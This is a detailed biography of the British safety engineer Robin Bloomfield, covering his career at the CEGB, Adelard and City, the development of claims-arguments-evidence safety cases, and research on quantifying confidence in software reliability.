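# Robin Bloomfield: a professional biography

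## Education, posts and honours

Robin Bloomfield is a British safety engineer who studies how to justify trusting computers with tasks in which failure could kill. He began his career in nuclear power at the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), which ran the power stations of England and Wales. In 1987 he helped to found Adelard, a consultancy on the safety of computer-based systems, and some years later he also became a professor at City University in London, now City St George's, University of London. He did much to develop the safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough to use, and since the late 2010s he has applied it to self-driving vehicles and AI.

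Bloomfield did not come to AI through machine learning, and his views on it are of interest for a different reason. Engineers who fit a safety system to a reactor have to decide whether to rely on it before any real emergency has tried it out. Developers of the most capable AI models face a decision of much the same form. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, a paper that Bloomfield co-wrote, note that AI developers and government AI institutes have become interested in safety cases, while safety practice in AI remains immature beside that of older industries. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, set out what the older practice demands. Testing alone cannot support very high confidence, so engineers must also understand thoroughly how the critical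 components work inside. (John Rushby is a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California.)

That standard is hard for neural networks to meet because their inner workings come from training rather than a designer's specification. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) still argue for systems engineering and object to the shift in attention from the safe use of AI to "safe AI".

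### The basic terms

A reactor shutdown system, for example, tracks quantities such as temperature and pressure, and when a reading crosses a set limit it drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. **Dependability** is the degree to which people can justifiably trust the system. It covers reliability (the system acts when it should), safety (nobody comes to harm) and security (an intruder cannot disable it). **Probability of failure on demand** is the chance that a protection system fails when it is called on to act. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years on average and this probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected rate of failed shutdowns is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years. **Assurance** means grounds for justified confidence that a claim about a system is true, such as the claim that this probability is no worse than 1 in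 1,000. A **safety case** is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. For the shutdown system, the evidence might include test results, an analysis of the program code and manufacturing records.

The probability of failure is a property of the equipment, whereas assurance depends on what people know about it. An excellent shutdown system could come with no assurance if nobody had kept the design records or tested it. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases*, a set of slides from Adelard, makes the same point with a question a customer or regulator might ask: how dependable is your claim about the dependability of your system?

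### Career record

The table follows the staff profile at City St George's, University of London. The undergraduate years and the date of the fellowship come instead from *Johnians elected Fellows of the Royal Academy of Engineering* (St John's College, Cambridge, 2014).

| Date | Post or honour | Commentary |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1976 | St John's College, Cambridge | BA in Natural Sciences, 1976; City lists only the MA, dated 1978 |
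| 1976–1987 | Research officer, CEGB | Design and validation of control and safety systems for nuclear power stations |
| 1987 | Founder, Adelard | One of the founding partners |
| 2000 | Professor of System and Software Dependability, City | Shared with Peter Bishop; another City document has 2001 |
| 2003–2011 | Head, Centre for Software Reliability, City | The university's research group on dependable computer systems |
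| 2014 | Fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering | Elected on 15 September |

Cambridge grants its BA graduates an MA after a few years without further study, so Bloomfield's 1978 MA does not mean that he returned to the university. He had by then been at the CEGB for two years. He became a chartered engineer in 1983, through the Institute of Energy. The earliest dated publication in City's profile comes from the end of his time at the CEGB. It is a 1986 article, written with P. K. D. Froome, on using formal methods (mathematical specification and proof) to assess software that must not fail.

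The start date of Bloomfield's professorship is unclear. City's profile dates his appointment to 2000, but the university's submission to the 2021 national research assessment, *Reducing risk in computer-based systems by using a "claims, arguments evidence" framework*, lists him as employed there since 2001. It gives the same year for Bishop, as does City's profile of Bishop. Bloomfield may have been appointed in 2000 and started in 2001, though no document confirms this. His profile also has a second entry, "Professor", from 2011. His headship of the Centre for Software Reliability ended that year, so the entry probably records a return to ordinary professorial duties rather than a new chair.

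Bloomfield was one of 59 engineers whom the Royal Academy of Engineering elected as fellows in 2014. The Academy's announcement, which the Centre for Software Reliability reproduced in part, credits him with "international leadership in the engineering of safety-critical systems containing software" and mentions his leadership at both Adelard and City. The Academy's *Annual Report Annex 2014/15* also lists both posts, Adelard first. City's profile dates the fellowship to October 2014, a few weeks after the election. The difference is trivial, but it makes the profile a less reliable source for exact dates.

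### A chair shared between two consultants

Bloomfield and Bishop shared one chair at City, in a computing subject, and both held it part-time. Both also worked at Adelard, where Bishop was chief scientist and where, according to City's profile, Bloomfield spent most of his time. They had backgrounds in the natural sciences and had previously worked in the electricity industry at the CEGB. Bishop, whose degrees are in physics, worked in the CEGB's research laboratories and took a large part in assessing the software of the primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk.

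For eight years Bloomfield also ran the research centre on these terms. Adelard's clients had real systems to assess, which gave the academics problems to work on and somewhere to try out their methods, while the firm had ready access to the centre's specialists in probability. According to City's submission, the collaboration with Adelard had a major impact in fields that include nuclear power, railways and air traffic management.

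Bishop and Bloomfield's overlapping roles at City and Adelard make it hard to say who did what, or to find a disinterested judge of how well the method worked. The university's submission states openly that both professors were leading staff at Adelard. But universities write such documents to win credit for their research, and part of the evidence that industry uses the method is a count of software users supplied by Adelard, the software's vendor. The submission traces the method to research at the Centre for Software Reliability, while Stroud, writing from Adelard, begins its history with the firm's own manual on developing safety cases. Bishop and Bloomfield published *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* in 1998, before either had joined City, which supports the firm's claim to the origin, though the university has a better claim to later extensions.

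How long Bloomfield divided his week this way is uncertain, because the text of City's profile looks old. It describes his work in safety over "the past 20 yrs", while a June 2023 biography in the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Cases* has nearly the same sentence with 35 years. If both figures were right when written, City's text dates from about 2008. The 2021 submission still describes both men as part-time professors, without giving the proportions.

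### Advisory and professional posts

Bloomfield's public appointments began in nuclear safety but extended well beyond it. He was an independent member of NuSAC, the committee that advised on nuclear safety in Britain until it was disbanded. He also wrote the report *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* with Bev Littlewood, a professor at the Centre for Software Reliability, and I. Bainbridge. The Health and Safety Commission, then responsible for workplace safety in Britain, published it.

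Bloomfield's other posts concerned security and national infrastructure. City's profile lists his membership of the Cabinet Office's Information Assurance Research and Co-ordination Group and of a Treasury expert group on engineering infrastructure and interdependencies, which supported the revision of the government's infrastructure plans. Interdependencies allow trouble in one network to spread to another. For example, a power cut can disable the telephones that engineers need to reach each other and restore the power. In 2007 he co-chaired a joint US–EU workshop on the same problem for the EU. He was also the British member of a NATO research task on dual-use technologies, which have both civil and military uses. According to City's submission, he reviewed the Royal Academy of Engineering's 2018 report on cyber safety and resilience. His work on computer trading led to an invitation to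 give evidence to a parliamentary commission on banking in 2013.

Bloomfield chaired the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS), a group concerned with the safety of computers in industry, and sat for many years on the programme committee of Safecomp, a conference on computer safety, reliability and security. He has also been an associate editor-in-chief of *IEEE Security & Privacy*, a magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, for which he wrote short pieces such as "Resilient to the unexpected" (2011) and "Are Things Getting Worse?" (2012). Security matters to a safety engineer because anyone who can tamper with a shutdown system can cause the accident it exists to prevent, and one of Bloomfield's conference papers from 2013 is subtitled "If it's not secure, it's not safe".

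Few of these appointments have dates. St John's College named the nuclear, Cabinet Office and NATO posts in its 2014 announcement, so those posts had begun by then. The announcement's wording is so close to City's that both texts are probably based on the same biography, and their agreement therefore adds little independent support.

### Present position

The evidence that Bloomfield remained a professor at City up to 2026 is reasonably good. City's profile lists the chair as a current post, and although its text may be old, its list of publications runs to 2025. Documents written for other purposes are more useful. The position paper of October 2025 gives City St George's as his only affiliation. The review of DeepMind's safety case, dated April 2026, lists both City and the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, an organisation that runs part-time research fellowships. The contribution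 statement in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* credits him under methodology and writing. Arcadia Impact's call for applicants, with a deadline of 10 May 2026, names "Professor Robin Bloomfield" of City as the expert for a project on the review of frontier AI safety, planned for 1 June to 21 August.

These sources do not show whether the post is still part-time or still shared. City's profile of Bishop describes the joint chair in the present tense and calls Adelard part of NCC Group, a cyber security company. NCC Group's *Acquisition of Adelard LLP* dates the purchase to 21 April 2022, so at least part of the profile was written after the sale.

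Bloomfield was still a partner at Adelard in February 2021, when the firm announced his talk in *Robin Bloomfield, keynote speaker at Safety-Critical Systems Symposium (SSS'21)*. After Adelard was sold, Girlings, solicitors who worked on the sale, reported that Bloomfield and a fellow partner, Sofia Guerra, had accepted senior positions with NCC. The record of his work at Adelard ends with the biography that the Safety Critical Systems Club printed for its seminar on 29 June 2023, which describes him as leading the firm's work on automating certification and on the assurance of AI.

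From July 2024, his papers with Rushby list only City as his affiliation. This is weak evidence that he left Adelard, because someone with two employers may choose which one to list. The 2023 seminar, for example, listed him under Adelard although he was also a professor at City. In his slides of May 2026, Stroud thanks colleagues "past and present" and names Bloomfield first, but doesn't say whether he is a past or present colleague. Adelard's undated page for its course *Assurance of AI in high integrity systems* names Nick Chozos as the firm's lead for AI and human factors, a role that overlaps with the one Bloomfield had in 2023. Bloomfield may well have stepped back from the firm, but the last dated source that gives him an active post there is the biography of June 2023.

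## Arguing that a computer-based system is safe: nuclear power and Adelard

### The software at Sizewell B

In the early 1980s the CEGB proposed to build Sizewell B with computers that would shut down the reactor in an emergency. Its engineers already had ways to argue that hardware was reliable. They could measure how quickly components wore out and install spares in case one broke. Spare computers running the same program do not protect against a mistake in it, because they all contain the mistake and may all fail at the same moment, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The CEGB also could not hope to show that the program contained no mistakes. Decades later, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in *Safety Justification Frameworks* (2012) that engineers usually cannot prove software to be completely free of defects.

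The design did not rely wholly on software. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, a minister told MPs that a computer-based primary system would protect the reactor against all faults, and a non-computerised secondary system would protect it against the more likely ones. So only the computer-based system would protect against the rarest faults.

Sir Frank Layfield held a public inquiry into the station between 1983 and 1985. He heard evidence about the protection systems, but Hansard (1987) records that nobody submitted the detailed programs to him. The decision about the software fell to the regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. In a later parliamentary answer (Hansard, *Sizewell B*), a minister said that the inspectorate would not let the operator use the software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

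In *Safety and Assurance Cases* (2010), Bloomfield and Bishop trace Adelard's method to this period, when they and Peter Froome were involved with the Sizewell B protection system. They were writing about 25 years after the inquiry and do not say what each of the three contributed.

In *The application of formal methods to the assessment of high integrity software*, Bloomfield and Froome (1986) assessed a prototype reactor protection system. They specified what it should do in the Vienna Development Method, a notation precise enough for mathematical reasoning. They then translated the specification into Prolog, a logic-based programming language, which gave them a second version of the program. In back-to-back testing, engineers feed the same inputs to both versions and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one version is wrong.

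Bloomfield and Froome judged the technique superior to informal analysis, but they based this on a single case study that they had carried out themselves. The technique can also miss a dangerous condition that the specification omits, because both versions may omit it too and their outputs will then agree. Formal methods could supply strong evidence about a program, but someone still had to argue from that evidence that the reactor was safe.

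### From a consultation paper to a manual

After Bloomfield left the CEGB to found Adelard, he worked on government policy for safety-related software. In 1990 the Department of Trade and Industry published his consultation paper, *SafeIT*, and a companion paper on standards that he wrote with J. Brazendale. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had led the initiative, which aimed to prevent the hazards of rapid technical change rather than to deal with a known danger. *SafeIT* called for coordinated work on standards, research, technology transfer and training.

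The Ministry of Defence had a more pressing reason to act, because it had found defects in systems already in service. In 1989 it issued a draft of Defence Standard 00-55, which called for mathematical verification and statistical testing of safety-critical software. Attempts to keep systems outside the standard by classifying them as not safety-critical helped to show that the ministry needed a broader one. It issued the broader standard, 00-56, in 1991 to cover whole systems.

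The full version of 00-55 followed in 1997. Bloomfield and Bishop call it the first standard to explicitly require a software safety case, and report that Adelard drafted the safety case requirements. It gave suppliers more freedom in how they justified their software, but it also ranked the evidence, an approach Bloomfield and Bishop summarise as "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried". Proof was usually preferable to statistics, numbers to qualitative judgement, and direct evidence to indirect.

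Adelard developed the method mainly with nuclear and European money. Bloomfield and Bishop first documented it in SHIP, an EU project on major industrial hazards, and then extended it in a British nuclear research programme. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) gives an example of why companies should care about more than accidents. Assessing the software of the reactor protection system at Darlington in Canada took about 50 person-years, probably more than writing it took. The assessment also delayed the reactor's start-up, losing many millions of dollars in income.

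Their remedy was to develop the safety case alongside the design. An engineer choosing between two designs would sketch a safety case for each and include the cost of making that case in the cost of the system. This favours simple designs and components with a known record, because it is easier to argue that they are safe.

Adelard published the full method in 1998 as the *Adelard Safety Case Development Manual* (ASCAD), written by Bloomfield, Bishop, Froome and C. C. M. Jones. In 2010 Bloomfield and Bishop described it as still the only such manual, although their reference list includes one that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, published in 2006.

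John McDermid and Tim Kelly at the University of York also developed a notation for structured safety cases, called Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Like Adelard's claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), it breaks a claim down into smaller claims and finally into evidence. GSN has separate symbols for context and assumptions, while CAE leaves more of this to written text. By 2010 GSN was the dominant notation in British defence, as Bloomfield and Bishop acknowledge. In a paper for the Safety Critical Systems Club, Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins of York credit both groups with the conceptual foundations of structured safety cases.

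Both notations resemble the account of everyday argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. It is less clear how much Adelard took from him. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (2004), Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra say that ASCAD was based on Toulmin's work and on their experience of real cases such as Sizewell B. But six years later Bloomfield and Bishop wrote that they had developed their approach "somewhat independently".

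### Building a case for a reactor trip system

In 2010 most safety cases were still loosely reasoned. Bloomfield and Bishop observed that writers broke claims down informally and seldom wrote out the argument connecting one level to the next. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (2014), Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova, who worked with him at both Adelard and City, proposed a small set of standard steps, the CAE blocks, derived from the structure of real cases. Each block includes a side-warrant, a statement of why the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one and under what conditions.

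Suppose engineers want to show that a reactor trip system, which shuts the reactor down automatically, fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. One line of the case, with invented figures, might run as follows.

1. **Concretion** makes a claim more precise. "Fails" could become "does not release the control rods within two seconds of two sensors reading above 500°C". The new claim also specifies the plant and the version of the equipment. The side-warrant is that the precise wording covers everything the original claim was meant to cover.

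2. **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts. The engineers could claim separately that the system meets its target when it enters service and that it will go on meeting it after repairs and updates. The side-warrant is that these two periods make up its whole working life. Maintenance procedures would support the claim about later years, and the remaining steps deal with entry into service.

3. **Calculation** derives one value from others. Suppose that the system has two identical channels, either of which can release the rods, and that the hardware of each fails on 1 demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The engineers allow a further 0.0002 for events that disable both, such as a fire, and 0.0005 for the software, which is the same in both. The total is 0.0008, just inside the target of 0.001. The side-warrant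 is that the three figures cover every way in which the system can fail, and that the channels are independent apart from the shared causes.

4. **Substitution** replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. Engineers cannot stage thousands of emergencies in a working reactor, so they test a copy of the software on a rig. The claim about the installed software becomes a claim about the copy. The side-warrant is that both run the same code on the same type of computer, and that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

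5. **Evidence incorporation** attaches the test results to the claim that the copy fails on at most 5 simulated emergencies in 10,000. How many tests this takes is a statistical question, one that Bloomfield's colleagues at City studied closely.

Setting the argument out this way shows where it is weak. A third identical channel would make independent failure of all the hardware very unlikely, but the total could not fall below 0.0007, because the software and shared events would be unchanged. To do much better, the engineers would need better software or a backup that works differently, such as Sizewell B's non-computerised secondary system. A real case would also be much larger. Bishop and colleagues list further claims that a failure-per-demand target depends on, including how well the channels are isolated, how often the equipment detects its own faults and how long repairs take.

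Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield (2015) report in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks* that the five blocks captured most of the reasoning in the defence, medical, financial and nuclear cases they reviewed. This is good evidence that the set is broad enough, but not that the reasoning in those cases was sound. A side-warrant makes an assumption explicit, but someone who knows the plant still has to judge whether it is true.

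Adelard also taught engineers to look at a system from three directions, which it drew as the corners of a triangle. The first is the system's safety behaviour, the subject of the example above. The second is compliance with accepted standards. Following a good standard gives some reason to trust the test records, though it does not show directly that the trip system works. The third is known vulnerabilities. Engineers start from the ways such equipment can go wrong and show that each is harmless or under control.

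The search for vulnerabilities matters because the rest of the case can be correct and still leave out a danger. Bishop and colleagues note that faults in the statement of requirements are a significant cause of failure in highly reliable computer systems. If the engineers in the example had overlooked an emergency in which pressure rises before temperature, the concretion step would have left it out, and so would every later step.

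### Adding deliberate attack

The test results in the trip-system example cover accidental emergencies, not tampering by an intruder. From the early 2010s Bloomfield worked on security-informed safety, which counts deliberate attack among the causes of harm. His main collaborators included Netkachova, Bishop and Robert Stroud.

*Security Informed Safety*, a set of slides by Bloomfield (2019), outlines the procedure. Analysts first write the safety case in CAE form and then ask how an attack could make each claim false. Next they look for security controls that would support the claim again, and check how those controls affect the design. The evidence needs the same scrutiny, because someone could falsify a test report or tamper with a software tool so that it inserts malicious code. Bloomfield's examples of real attacks include malware that investigators found in 2017 at a Middle Eastern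 petrochemical plant, where the intruders had interfered with the safety system.

Security also makes it harder to keep a proven system unchanged. An engineer who has tested a trip system thoroughly would like to run the same software for decades, but new methods of attack may force changes. In the example, the engineers would have to establish again, after every change to the code, that the installed software is equivalent to the tested copy. Bloomfield therefore recommends a "living" safety case that engineers revise as threats change.

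The largest application was to railways. Under the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), a control centre can radio a train permission to move, and equipment on board works out the train's position using transponders on the track. Adelard analysed the specification, then the risks to a British railway that used the system, and then the equipment on particular trains. Bloomfield, Bishop and Stroud published the method and its lessons in 2016 with M. Bendele and S. Tonks.

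One lesson was that equipment with little importance for safety can matter a great deal for security. An office system that cannot cause a collision may still give an attacker information or a way into the systems that can. Another was that operators should demand evidence that an outside supplier's service is dependable, instead of relying on a contract that promises it.

Adelard then applied CAE to road vehicles, using it in developing PAS 11281, a code of practice on how security affects the safety of connected vehicles. BSI, the British standards body, published the code in 2018. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government security body, sponsored it.

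### Uptake

Adelard's Assurance and Safety Case Environment (ASCE) is a program for drawing and maintaining cases. For the 2021 submission by City, University of London, Adelard supplied a count of more than 300 organisations worldwide that used the software. ASCE supports both CAE and GSN, and at least half of the organisations, more than 150, used CAE. The count does not cover how many cases they had written or how good the cases were.

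City's submission also describes CAE blocks as a core part of the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 guideline on assessing nuclear software. This is a notable success but not an independent endorsement, because Netkachova and colleagues mention that their team had worked on drafting guidance for the agency on that subject. Better evidence comes from the British nuclear regulator, the HSE, whose assessment of the control systems for EDF and Areva's proposed reactor lists "Claims-Argument-Evidence" among its abbreviations. Bishop and colleagues also describe CAE as the basis of the wider British review of new reactor designs.

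### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The most damaging criticism of safety cases came after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise.

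Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, discusses Haddon-Cave's findings alongside the objections of Nancy Leveson, a prominent American critic of safety cases. Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it is not, which is known as confirmation bias. If they write the case after the design is finished, they are under more pressure to reach the expected answer, and the work comes too late to improve the system, so the case serves only to satisfy a requirement.

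Critics and advocates of safety cases read the Nimrod review differently. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care, which places the fault in how people carried out the work. The critics can fairly answer that if skilled organisations so easily reduce a method to paperwork, the method itself has a problem.

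Hawkins, who defends safety cases, accepts that poor ones are common and proposes a different way of writing them. After each step of the argument, writers would look for reasons why it might be wrong before going on, and independent reviewers would examine the result. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the criticism that safety cases come only at the end of a project, but they regard confirmation bias as a credible risk. Bishop and Bloomfield had warned in 1998 against treating the safety case as a "bolt-on" accessory, and the vulnerability corner of Adelard's triangle requires engineers to look for problems. In later work, Bloomfield and Rushby made recorded doubts, or defeaters, a formal part of the case.

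Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist at Bielefeld University, replied more sharply on a professional mailing list. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), he asked why confirmation bias, if it was such a problem, did not affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf. The comparison is useful because those engineers mostly check designs against detailed rules, and they too can see what they expect to see. But it shows at most that safety cases are no worse than checking designs against rules. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, citing research that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

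Experiments have not settled the dispute. Habli and colleagues, writing for the Safety Critical Systems Club, call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak, although they work in the field. Evidence is hard to gather because serious accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases confidential, and nobody is likely to pay to develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without. The objection about bias remains a strong reason for hostile, independent review, but there is no good evidence that a rulebook alone would do better.

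### The sale to NCC Group

In April 2022 the partners sold the business to NCC Group. The buyer's *Notes to the Financial Statements* for the year to May 2022 put the price at £3 million for substantially all of Adelard's assets. NCC paid £1.0 million in cash, and the rest depended on the transfer of client contracts and on revenue in the following year. NCC provisionally valued the goodwill at £1.1 million and other intangible assets at £1.3 million, which together made up most of the price.

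NCC Group's stated reasons for buying Adelard closely match the direction of Bloomfield's work over the previous decade. NCC wanted to offer customers safety and security together, and to do more work on industrial control systems, a market it expected to grow strongly over the next ten years. Buying Adelard would also let it extend its risk management services to systems whose failure could injure people.

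## Working out how much confidence is justified: research at City

A CAE case sets out which evidence supports which claim, but a regulator also needs to know how strongly to believe the result. Bloomfield worked on this question with colleagues at the Centre for Software Reliability, including Bev Littlewood, a statistician who founded the centre in 1983 and directed it until Bloomfield took over in 2003. According to his City St George's profile, Littlewood also sat on the government's nuclear safety advisory committee from 1990 to 2005 and took part in its long arguments over the Sizewell B software. He brought to this work the mathematics of software failure, which he had studied since the early 1970s, and an interest in how much anyone can rigorously claim about a system.

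Lorenzo Strigini, an electronic engineer, came to the centre from Italy's National Research Council in 1995 and directed it from 2012 to 2024. He specialises in fault tolerance, the design of systems that keep working when part of them fails. His profile at City St George's describes probability as an aid to "clarifying and debugging the reasoning" behind safety decisions. That description fits most of the results below. Few of them estimate precisely how safe a system is, but several show that a common way of arguing for safety proves less than it seems to.

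### The limits of testing

The engineers with the reactor trip system want to show that it fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, so they test it on realistic simulated emergencies. If its true probability of failure were exactly 1 in 1,000, it would have a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing *n* tests in a row. That chance drops to 1% when *n* reaches 4,603, so 4,603 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the system meets its target. A test rig can run that many. But if the system fails a test, the engineers will repair the program, and strictly they must then start counting again, because the repaired program is a different one.

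A target ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests, about 46,000. *Computer trading and systemic risk* (Bloomfield and Wetherilt, 2012) reports that British primary protection systems have had to meet targets between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Engineers generally consider these targets modest compared with those for aircraft and defence systems. Nuclear designers can accept them because emergencies are rare and there are other barriers if the primary system fails.

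In civil aviation, the usual target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating this would take about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 525,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 525 years.

Littlewood and Strigini made the general argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), two years before Strigini moved to City. By their rule of thumb, someone who starts with no firm view of a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000. They also considered mathematical proof, experience with similar products and the record of failures during debugging as sources of confidence. All of these help, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think these sources could close a gap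 of several orders of magnitude.

### A worst case from the number of faults

Developers can often roughly estimate how many faults a program contains from its length and their record with similar programs. They cannot work out from that number how often the program will fail, because one fault may cause a failure every day and another only once in a century. Littlewood had raised this problem in the title of a 1980 paper, *What makes a reliable program – few bugs, or a small failure rate*.

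Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) showed how to calculate an upper limit on a program's expected failure rate from its initial number of faults in *A Conservative Theory for Long-Term Reliability-Growth Prediction*. If a program starts with *N* faults and its engineers remove each one as soon as it causes a failure, the expected failure rate after an operating time *T* is at most *N*/(*eT*), where *e* is about 2.718.

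A fault that causes failures at a rate λ per hour has a probability *e*^(−λ*T*) of causing none by time *T*, and so of still being in the program. Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that time is therefore λ*e*^(−λ*T*). This is small when λ is large, because the fault has almost certainly caused a failure and been removed, and when λ is tiny, because the fault is probably still there but rarely causes failures. The contribution is greatest at λ = 1/*T*, where it is 1/(*eT*). No fault can contribute more than this on average, so *N* faults contribute at most *N*/(*eT*).

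With 10 faults and 1,000 hours of operation, the bound is 10/(2.718 × 1,000), or about 0.0037 failures per hour (one failure every 272 hours). After 10,000 hours, the bound is ten times lower. The engineers do not need to know anything about the individual faults, and they can make the prediction before the program has run.

The result depends on several assumptions. Each fault must cause failures at a constant rate, so people must keep using the program in the same way. The engineers must notice every failure, and every repair must work and add no new fault. The bound also applies to an average, so a particular program may do worse, and *N* is itself an estimate. Bishop and Bloomfield returned to the theory twice, according to the publication list at City St George's, University of London. A 2002 paper starts from a prior estimate of the remaining defects, and a 2003 paper assumes that failure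 rates follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve on which a few faults cause failures far more often than the rest. Such an assumption can lower the bound, since the faults can no longer all have the worst possible rate.

The bound does not remove the limits of testing, however. Even a program with one fault would need about 370 million hours of operation before the formula gave a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

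### Two arguments for the same claim

If one argument is not convincing enough, an engineer can add another. British nuclear regulators expect more than one, an approach that Bloomfield and Wetherilt summarise as "Do everything and do it at least twice". The developer must show that it produced the software to an excellent standard, and independent assessors must build confidence in the finished product through their own analysis and tests.

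In *Multi-legged arguments*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003) asked how much confidence a second leg adds to an argument. One leg might use testing, and the other a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Suppose engineers judge that each leg has a 5% chance of being unsound. If the legs were independent, the chance that both are unsound would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But the tests and the proof may both rely on the same statement of what the system should do. If 2 percentage points of each leg's 5% come from the chance that this statement is wrong, the chance that both legs are unsound is about 2.1%, more than eight times the figure for independent legs.

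Separate teams and separate methods do not guarantee independence either, because two assessors may have trouble with the same difficult part of a design. The centre had already learned this from software. Developers sometimes write two versions of a program in the hope that they will fail on different occasions. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that each version fails on a tenth of those, and that neither fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together once in a million demands. In fact they do so once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), because both have trouble with the same demands. City, University of London says its researchers' models have shown that the claim that such versions fail independently is not credible.

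Littlewood and his City colleague David Wright (2007) worked through an idealised two-legged argument in detail. In one plausible case, the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. In others, a wholly favourable second leg left them *less* confident than before. This is possible because favourable evidence can cast doubt on its source. A spotless test record may mean that the program is excellent, or that the equipment checking its answers cannot detect failures.

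A second line of defence is still useful. In 2014 Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood, Strigini and two colleagues published a bound for a protection system with one channel that contains software and one that contains only hardware, much like the arrangement at Sizewell B. The method assumes the worst about where the software fails, so engineers don't need to know where its weaknesses lie. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hardware channel fails on 1 in 100 demands of an awkward type and 1 in 10,000 of all others, that 5% of demands are awkward, and that the software fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall. In the worst case, every software failure falls on an awkward demand, and both channels fail together on 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of demands, or 1 in 100,000. That is about 17 times the rate if the channels failed independently, but still 100 times lower than the rate for the software alone.

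Executives of Radiy, a Ukrainian supplier of nuclear control equipment, told City, University of London that its modelling had affected their strategic decision to build diverse designs into their products. The university had asked for letters of support, so the testimony is friendly, but it does concern a specific decision.

### Putting a number on doubt

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argued in *Confidence: Its role in dependability cases for risk assessment* (2007) that a claim about risk is incomplete until someone says how likely it is to be true. Engineers sometimes reason that if they are 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands, they can surely rely on a rate of 1 in 1,000. In 2011 the three joined Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo, another City researcher, to work out what such a estimate and the confidence in it support, in *Towards a formalism for conservative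 claims about the dependability of software-based systems*.

Let *y* be the claimed bound on the probability of failure and *x* the doubt about it. With probability 1 − *x* the claim is true, and the system fails on at most a fraction *y* of demands. With probability *x* the claim is false, and nothing rules out a system that fails every time. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is therefore

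(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

For the engineer with 99% confidence, *x* is 0.01 and the result is slightly over 1 in 100, ten times worse than the figure the engineer claimed. A tighter claim would hardly help, because the doubt alone would contribute 1 in 100 even if *y* were zero.

A claimed bound of 1 in 10,000 supports 1 in 1,000 only if the doubt is no larger than about 0.0009, which means confidence of at least 99.91%. An expert who makes judgements at that level should be wrong about once in 1,100 times, and it is hard to see how anyone could build up a record long enough to show this. If the engineers treat their 99% confidence from the 4,603 successful tests as a degree of belief, the worst case is only about 1 in 91.

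An obvious objection to the formula is that it is too pessimistic to use. It assigns all the doubt to the possibility that the system never works, but such a system would fail its first test and nobody would install it. A regulator who took the worst case literally might reject good equipment.

City's researchers defend the pessimism on practical grounds. A full statistical treatment would require an expert to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can do honestly. They argue that the complexity of such methods encourages shortcuts, and that a conservative version is simpler to apply while still guarding against over-optimism. In that version, the expert states only one belief, and the researchers assume the worst about everything else.

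Their research also shows how to improve the worst case by combining the expert's belief with a record of successful operation. If the expert starts with 95% confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 20. If the system then handles 1,000 demands without failing, it cannot be one that always fails, and one that fails on 1 demand in 10 would almost certainly have been caught. The worst remaining possibility is a system that fails roughly once in 1,000 demands, for much the same reason that the worst fault in the 1996 derivation had a rate of 1/*T*. The worst-case probability falls to about 1 in 8,400.

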